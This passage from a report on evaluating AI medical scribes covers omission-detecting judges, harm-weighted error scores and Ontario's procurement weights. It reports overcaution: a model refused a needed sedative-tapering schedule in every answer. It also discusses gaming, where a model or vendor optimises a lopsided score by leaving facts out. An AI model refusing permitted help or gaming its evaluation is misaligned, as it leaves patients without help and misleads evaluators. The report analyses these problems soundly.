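4. The pipeline takes a second look at the facts that seem to be absent.
5. It flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

In the Ellis example, the list would include that penicillin once made Margaret's throat swell. The pipeline would presumably grade this fact as critical, find it missing from the draft and flag the note.

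The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement. When an ordinary judge received the list but still gave a single overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts on each fact raised it to 0.79.

The final rule for flagging a note also matters, because a single missing fact barely changes the average. Clean notes covered an average of 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. In one test, a cut-off based on this average caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. Both rules flagged 2.1% of clean notes.

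A single prompt can do a similar job. The optimiser produced one with instructions to list the transcript's facts and then check each one, but the prompt worked well only after Fox and colleagues let the model reason at length before answering.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged (false alarms) | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
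| Notes that state the fact elsewhere flagged | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

Both methods still miss most omissions. They catch almost none when the note states the omitted fact elsewhere. Such an omission is harmless if the next doctor reads the whole note. But the remaining statement was nearly always under a different heading, so a doctor who checks only the allergy list could miss an allergy.

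The pipeline is also poor at catching false statements, because an invented fact doesn't remove any of the listed facts. Its paired discrimination was 0.66, while the single prompt scored 0.98 on added or altered facts. The pipeline therefore needs a separate accuracy judge.

Since Fox and colleagues built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, it may favour methods that do the same. A simpler fact-listing method with different prompts did about as well as the pipeline, so the advantage doesn't depend on the pipeline's prompts. A physician on the team also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had reached which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. But no independent clinician has confirmed that the deleted facts belonged in the notes.

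The detection and false-alarm rates changed sharply on 261 commercial scribe notes from the census by Fox and colleagues. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those with no verified error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with an omission and 44.2% of those with no error, though some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the census missed. With a stricter cut-off, chosen on the same notes, the single prompt's rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. A hospital would need to set the cut-off on a sample of its own notes.

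### What a passing score is worth

An ordinary judge can rate a note as safe because it fails to detect what is missing. Suppose that 15.4% of notes omit something important, as in the census, and that the best of the eight judges checks them all with the error rates from the benchmark. Of the notes that pass, 15.1% would still have an omission, so a pass is almost no evidence that a note is complete. The figure would be 12.4% with the pipeline and 10.9% with the single prompt. The true share of notes with omissions may be higher than 15.4%, since AI reviewers produced the census figure and Fox and colleagues think the reviewers probably undercounted omissions.

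Clinicians missed many errors of both kinds, while ordinary judges missed mainly omissions. Adding such a judge to a clinician's review could therefore catch many of the false statements the clinician overlooked, but it would miss nearly all of the overlooked omissions.

These scores could also mislead a hospital choosing between scribes. A scribe that writes less makes fewer statements that can be wrong, and a judge that detects few omissions will deduct little for them. If a vendor tuned its product to raise such a score, the drafts could lose important facts while the score improved. The benchmark didn't test this, but it would follow from the judges' results.

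## How an evaluation should weight each kind of error

A hospital that compares AI scribes by their total number of errors counts a missing allergy the same as a missing hobby. Every overall score weights errors against each other, at least implicitly. An evaluation can make this weighting explicit by giving each error a harm weight, which is the number of points deducted for that error, based on its expected harm.

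The weight for each kind of error is the product of every factor in the expected-harm formula except the number of errors. Researchers have rough figures for the miss rate, but almost none for how often clinicians act on an error or how often a later safeguard stops it. Existing schemes therefore rely on severity ratings or ignore harm.

### Schemes in use

The simplest scheme records only whether a type of error occurred. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* gave each of six scribes a tick for any type of error that reviewers saw at least once. All six got a tick for deleted words or omissions, so the ticks don't show whether a scribe left out one fact or fifty.

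Most tests count errors instead, and some convert the counts into an F1 score:

**F1 = 2 × correct facts ÷ (2 × correct facts + missing facts + wrong facts)**

This formula gives a missing fact and a wrong one the same weight. A draft with 18 correct facts scores 0.95 whether it leaves out two facts or adds two invented ones.

Questionnaires such as the PDQI-9 ask clinicians to rate the whole note. Foo and colleagues, who compared four Australian scribes with doctors, used a version with ten items, each scored from 1 to 5. A note with an invented drug could lose at most 8 of its 50 points on the two items for accuracy and freedom from hallucination, and a rambling, badly arranged note could lose just as many on the two for organisation and succinctness.

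Three general practitioners watched a video of each consultation and rated the notes without knowing who or what had written them. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for thoroughness and 0.75 for accuracy, but only 0.30 for freedom from hallucination and roughly zero for freedom from bias. These figures apply to the average of the three raters' scores, so a hospital that used one rater would get less reliable scores. One rater gave the doctors' notes an average of 27 out of 50, and another gave the same notes 46. Foo and colleagues suspect that raters preferred notes that resembled their own.

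In their Californian pilot, Taylor and colleagues scored each draft by the severity of its errors. A draft started with 4 points, one each for omissions, hallucinations, accidental inclusions and bias, and lost 0.2 points for each step on a severity scale from 0 to 5. Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to rate a draft, but the score can rank a draft with one very severe error above a draft with several milder ones. A single error rated 5 leaves 3.0 points, while three different kinds of error, each rated 2, leave 2.8. The median draft scored a perfect 4.0, so reporting only the median would hide the 5.3% of drafts that contained a serious error.

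Draper and colleagues, in their British test of seven scribes, tried both a linear and an exponential scale. Each error's weight, *w*, was the average of the four doctors' ratings, from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). The linear Impact Score is *w*. The exponential Impact Score is *e*^*w* − *e*, where *e* is about 2.72, which gives 0, 4.7, 17.4, 51.9 and 146 points for the five levels. A fatal error counts as much as 31 negligible ones (level 2) on the exponential scale, compared with two and a half on the linear scale.

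Draper and colleagues chose the exponential curve because they assumed that a few serious errors may matter more than many minor ones. They did not use data on harm from notes to set its steepness. Averaging the ratings before applying the curve also reduces the influence of a doctor who sees a grave danger that the others miss. If one doctor rates an error 5 (fatal) and three rate it 3, the average of 3.5 converts to 30 points. Converting each rating to points first and then averaging would give 49.

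In a large test using GPT-4, Asgari and colleagues labelled errors only as major or minor. Draper and colleagues report that Asgari's team also combined each error's clinical impact with its probability of occurring. Safety engineers often do this with a grid called a risk matrix, in which a rare, grave error and a common, mild one can receive the same risk level. Probability here means how often the error occurs in drafts, so the matrix doesn't account for whether a reviewer catches the error or anyone acts on it.

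A Japanese hospital applied the major and minor labels to errors in discharge summaries that therapists wrote with AI. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations, of which 10 were major. Five of the 6 fabrications were major, compared with 5 of the 12 contextual errors, the category closest to misattribution. The only omission was also major. These proportions come from too few errors to be used for setting weights.

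MED-OMIT, a metric for summaries of medical conversations, uses a language model to estimate how important each missing fact is to the list of possible diagnoses, and weights the fact accordingly. A missing symptom therefore counts for more than missing small talk. The metric could still undervalue a penicillin allergy, which may not help explain a cough but rules out some treatments for it.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores omissions and commissions separately, though for medical advice rather than records. It gives language models 60 clinical scenarios and scores each answer from 0 to 4 for harm by omission and from 0 to 3 for harm by commission. It also multiplies the omission score by a weight from 1 to 4, according to the clinical stakes. In one scenario, a patient with ten days' supply of alprazolam left asks how to taper the drug, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly.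 Claude Opus declined to give a schedule in all five of its answers and scored 2 for omission each time.

The two scales can rank models in opposite orders. GPT-5.2 scored lower than Claude Opus for harm by commission (0.09 vs. 0.16) but higher for harm by omission (1.13 vs. 0.79). Part of the omission gap is an artefact, because many of GPT-5.2's answers were empty after reaching a length limit, and the benchmark scored them as complete omissions.

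### One set of ratings, several rankings

Taylor and colleagues published counts of each kind of error at each severity rating, so anyone can rescore their pilot with different weights. The last column of the table below is the sum of hallucinations and accidental inclusions, which roughly corresponds to commission errors.

| Points for ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Omissions | Hallucinations | Accidental inclusions | Hallucinations plus inclusions |
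|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (plain count) | 64 | 41 | 33 | 74 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (linear) | 129 | 109 | 74 | 183 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 (each step doubles) | 190 | 180 | 110 | 290 |
| 0, 4.7, 17.4, 51.9, 146 (exponential Impact Score) | 932 | 1,038 | 542 | 1,580 |
| 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 (each step triples) | 538 | 569 | 303 | 872 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 (serious errors only) | 7 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Omissions rank above hallucinations in the first three rows and below them in the rest. If each step up the severity scale multiplies the weight by the same factor, the order reverses at a factor of about 2.3. The pilot doesn't show whether an error rated 5 is twice or three times as harmful as one rated 4, so we can't tell from its data whether the factor should be above or below 2.3. The weights in the exponential row transfer only roughly, because the British and Californian scales define their levels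 differently.

Any of these results could reverse if reviewers miss one kind of error more often than the other. Among serious errors, hallucinations lead omissions by 9 to 7, but omissions would do more expected harm if reviewers missed them more than about 1.3 times as often as hallucinations. On the linear scale, hallucinations would overtake omissions if reviewers missed hallucinations about 1.2 times as often. The experiments on reviewers found similar miss rates for omissions and false statements, but were much too small to detect differences of this size.

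The order also depends on how an evaluator groups the errors. When hallucinations and accidental inclusions count as one category, that category ranks first in every row. Omissions would match it on the linear scale only if reviewers missed them 1.4 times as often as the combined errors, or twice as often among serious errors. However, the pilot's method favours the combined category, because a draft could add two errors to it but only one omission.

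All of these rankings are uncertain because the numbers are small. If one physician had rated a hallucination 4 instead of 5, the total for hallucinations on the tripling scale would fall from 569 to 515, below the total for omissions. Sixteen coin tosses would split 9 to 7 or more unevenly about 80% of the time. Among serious errors, even the combined category's 14 to 7 lead is no larger than chance alone would produce about one time in five.

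### Weighting the kind of error or the fact

The kind of error explains only about 5% of the variation in the Californian ratings. The average rating was 2.0 for omissions, 2.2 for accidental inclusions and 2.7 for hallucinations, and all three kinds had ratings from 1 to 5. Some of the remaining variation comes from differences between physicians, since only one rated each draft. Still, a fixed weight for each kind would leave out most of what the physicians considered important.

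*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that an AI scribe with video made 36 commission errors in its medication histories. Nine were wrong dates of birth, which hospital software could usually correct, and one was the prawn allergy recorded as "nil known". If an evaluation weighted every commission error equally, the wrong dates together would count nine times as much as the allergy.

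It makes more sense to weight an error by the fact it concerns and what the next reader is likely to do with that fact. Doctors consult an allergy list before they prescribe, so an error there can lead directly to a dangerous prescription. A patient's regular doctor often has a separate list of the patient's drugs, as in the Irish study of discharge summaries, so an evaluation could weight a missing drug more heavily in a referral letter than in a note for the patient's regular clinic.

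Clinicians may also agree more about how dangerous an error is than about what kind it is. Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) had three physicians check AI notes of simulated ward rounds in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*. The physicians' initial agreement was 0.58 on whether each item was correct, missing, partly wrong or unsupported, and 0.91 on how much harm an error could do (1 would again be perfect). The first task was harder because it included deciding whether there was an error. The physicians in Toronto who rated errors in admission orders agreed only modestly about severity, so the 0.91 may not hold elsewhere.

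The kind of error still matters for the other factors in the formula. A false "no known allergies" gives the next doctor less reason to ask than a blank field does. If a draft lost Margaret Ellis's penicillin allergy, an evaluator could deduct 16 points for the danger, then multiply that by 1.5 if the draft denied the allergy outright. The 1.5 would be a guess, and the evaluator should label it as one. Until someone measures these effects, evaluators can reasonably start with equal weights for errors that affect the same fact, then check whether a different multiplier changes the result.

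Giving each fact a fixed weight can't work for every patient. An invented aspirin allergy is more dangerous for someone with chest pain than for someone with a sprained ankle. Gringras instead assigns a separate weight to each scenario. A scribe test with scripted consultations could do the same, since the evaluators know in advance what is wrong with each patient.

### A fixed penalty for fabrication

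An evaluation should arguably penalise every fabrication, whatever fact it concerns. A doctor who finds an invented referral in a draft can no longer assume that the other lines came from the conversation, and has to check them all. This takes time even if the referral was harmless, and a severity rating for that one line doesn't include the extra time.

The legal argument is that a signed note is evidence. If it records an examination that nobody performed, the clinician has signed a false account of the care. False statements are also easier to copy than omissions, so a fabrication may reach documents that the evaluation doesn't cover.

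A fixed penalty needs a firm definition of fabrication, though, and evaluators don't have one. Foo and colleagues counted anything that raters couldn't verify from the consultation as a hallucination. By that standard, the doctors' own notes had more hallucinations than those of three of the four scribes. One doctor recorded a high body mass index when the conversation had mentioned only weight. Another listed a liver function test after telling the patient, "let's get some blood tests done". The doctors were recording their own reasoning and plans, but a fixed penalty would treat these entries like an invented cancer. Vachhani and colleagues accepted reasonable inferences. Doing the same here would have removed about three-quarters of the deductions from the doctors' notes, assuming a fixed penalty per flagged note.

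The penalty would also count some of the danger twice, because a severity-based score already deducts more for the average hallucination. The argument from trust justifies an extra deduction only for harm that severity ratings leave out.

A narrower penalty would avoid most of these problems. It could apply whenever a note records an examination, test, treatment or consent discussion that didn't happen. Reviewers can usually check such events against a recording or by asking the doctor, and the rule wouldn't penalise a reasonable inference. It would also cover misattributions that a penalty for pure invention would miss, such as when a scribe records a patient's description of a rash over the phone as a physical examination.

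### Long notes and sparse notes

An evaluation should penalise both omissions and fabrications. If it penalised only omissions, a scribe that pasted the whole transcript into the record would get a perfect score, and if it penalised only fabrications, so would a blank page. LLM judges that rarely notice omissions come close to penalising only fabrications, whatever weights their designers chose.

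The intensive care test by Verma and colleagues shows a milder version of this trade-off. The physicians broke five simulated cases into individual facts and checked notes from two AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 535 words | 1,094 words |
| Facts omitted | 21.6% | 9.3% |
| Unsupported statements (commission errors) | 1.3% | 3.9% |
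| Facts partly wrong or incomplete | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Facts correct | 69.1% | 80.3% |
| Errors with moderate or greater potential for harm, per case | 0.2 | 0 |

The newer model wrote twice as much, omitted less than half as many facts and made three times as many unsupported statements, though this last increase could be due to chance. One note added that no transfusion was needed, and another that the team would clarify the patient's wishes about resuscitation, although nobody had discussed either.

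Verma and colleagues gave every fact equal weight, and the newer model was clearly better by that measure. If partial errors are ignored, it would lose its lead only if unsupported statements were weighted more than 4.7 times as heavily as omissions. The older model would score better if an evaluation counted only unsupported statements, even though it left out more than a fifth of the facts. The two models' severity ratings barely differ, because almost all of the errors had little or no potential for harm.

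Longer notes don't necessarily contain more false statements. In an earlier round, Verma and colleagues rewrote the older model's instructions twice to demand more complete notes. Its notes on one case grew from 364 to 515 words, while omissions fell from 31.6% to 16.9% and unsupported statements fell from 0.6% to none. These results are probably better than they would be on other cases, because the same case was used to improve the instructions. Longer notes aren't necessarily more complete either, since Draper and colleagues found no clear relationship between a note's length and its number of errors.

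Length also adds to note bloat. In the Australian comparison by Foo and colleagues, the scribe with the best scores for accuracy and thoroughness did poorly on succinctness, while another had the opposite strengths. Overall, they scored 45 and 44 out of 50. A clinic that receives long, complicated referrals and one that mostly treats sore throats might reasonably choose different scribes, but the overall scores are too close to help either clinic decide.

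Gringras makes a related argument about training language models. If developers penalize harmful statements heavily and omissions hardly at all, a model scores best by declining to answer when it is unsure. An AI scribe tuned to a similarly lopsided score could learn to leave out a drug name that was unclear in the audio.

### The weight of accuracy in Ontario's procurement

Weights affect which products doctors use. In April 2025, Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, set up a list of approved AI scribes that healthcare providers could buy. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of the 530 points used to score bidders, or 4%.

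| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note templates, languages and other clinical features | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |

A bidder needed 371 points in total, with no minimum on any single criterion. The average approved vendor scored 405 points, including 12 for accuracy. It would still have passed, with 393 points, if it had scored zero for accuracy.

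The accuracy points came from two simulated recordings. Vendors ran the recordings through their own software and sent the notes to clinicians for evaluation. All 20 approved vendors produced notes with errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine included fabrications, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six missed them in both.

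The Auditor General of Ontario recommended a higher weight for accuracy and a minimum score. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejected the higher weight, arguing that the combined weight of its mandatory and scored requirements was appropriate. The mandatory stage required comprehensive notes, but vendors only had to attest that their products complied.

The minimum is probably the more useful of the two changes. As long as points are interchangeable, a vendor can make up for recording the wrong drug by having a local head office, whatever the exact weights. A higher weight would also make the score depend more on a test of only two notes. The auditor warned that vendors could have run the recordings several times or altered the results, although they had signed a statement that the notes were unedited. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, two Ontario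 physicians who use and study these tools argue that the agency's reliance on vendors' own reports was a more serious problem than the hallucinations.

The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as procurement is disciplined and people review the notes. Ontario's doctors had guidelines for reviewing drafts, but the approved AI scribes didn't have to require doctors to confirm their review. Supply Ontario has agreed to look into making this a requirement in future contracts.

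### A practical scorecard

A hospital could avoid many of these problems by publishing separate totals for omissions, fabrications, misattributions and alterations, each broken down by severity, instead of one score. A single total would have hidden the difference between the two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested. With separate totals, readers who disagree with the hospital's weights can also apply their own.

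The severity levels need written rules. Terms such as "very relevant", which Draper and colleagues used for level 4, leave much to each doctor's judgement, and Taylor and colleagues warn that their own ratings would need calibrating at each institution. A rule can instead name the decision that depends on the fact, as in this example:

| Level | Rule | Examples from the Ellis draft |
|---|---|---|
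| Critical | A clinician could give or withhold a treatment because of this line, with a risk of serious injury | Missing penicillin reaction; husband's warfarin |
| Moderate | The error could delay care or cause a less dangerous treatment mistake | Invented referral; doubled ramipril dose |
| Minor | The error is unlikely to change anyone's care | None |

Clinicians might well disagree about the ramipril, since a frail patient who faints could break a hip. They can settle that before the test and apply the same answer to every product.

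Written rules can also miss harm. In *IatroBench*, the main judge, a language model, found no omission harm in 477 of the 551 answers that a second, more structured evaluation had marked down for it. Gringras blames the scoring rules, which capped the penalty for any refusal that pointed the patient to usable help. Two physicians who applied the same rules agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other. The structured evaluation, which another language model performed, may also have been too harsh. A hospital could find such problems early by testing its rules on notes with planted errors of known importance.

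Reviewers should also use the scorecard on notes that people wrote about the same consultations, without knowing which notes are which. In the test by Foo and colleagues, the doctors' notes had the lowest average, 38 out of 50, compared with 40 to 45 for the scribes, though the overall difference could be due to chance. Without the doctors' notes, a reader might have taken 40 for a poor result. Reviewers also need to allow for findings that doctors record but don't say aloud, or they will count them as fabrications. The simplest way to check is to ask the doctor who saw the patient.

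A limit on critical errors would prevent a dangerous product from passing because it scored well elsewhere, but it requires a much larger test than Ontario's. A scribe that records a wrong drug in 5% of its notes would get through two recordings without such an error 90% of the time. A hospital would need about 300 notes without a critical error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Even with the 356 drafts in the Californian pilot, the true share with a serious error could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 8%. A limit of zero would also make the result depend mostly on the size of the test, because any scribe will eventually make a critical error if the hospital checks enough notes.

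Finally, the hospital should compare products under several sets of weights. If one product ranks first under all of them, the choice of weights doesn't matter. If the order changes, the hospital can report the weight at which it changes, such as the factor of 4.7 in the intensive care test. Its clinicians can then discuss whether an unsupported statement is that much worse than an omission in their own department, which is easier than choosing an exact weight.

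Better weights will require data on patient outcomes. In the editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) call for systematic measurement of errors and harms, and for a comparison of clinical outcomes between scribes and other ways of taking notes. They point out that ordinary documentation has risks too, since burnt-out, overloaded clinicians make mistakes that scribes might help prevent. A scribe could therefore make more errors in its notes and still leave patients safer overall, and a score based on the notes alone would not show this.

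Coiera and Fraile-Navarro suggest that regulators could require incident reports, monitoring after a product goes on sale, and repeat evaluations when the underlying model changes. Incident reports would be most useful for setting weights if they recorded the kind of error, the fact it affected, whether the reviewer had missed it and what the next clinician did. Repeat evaluations matter because a vendor can replace the model behind a scribe without changing the product's name. In the intensive care test, the next version of the same model wrote notes twice as long with a different mix of errors, so a hospital's results from the older version would have been wrong for the newer one.
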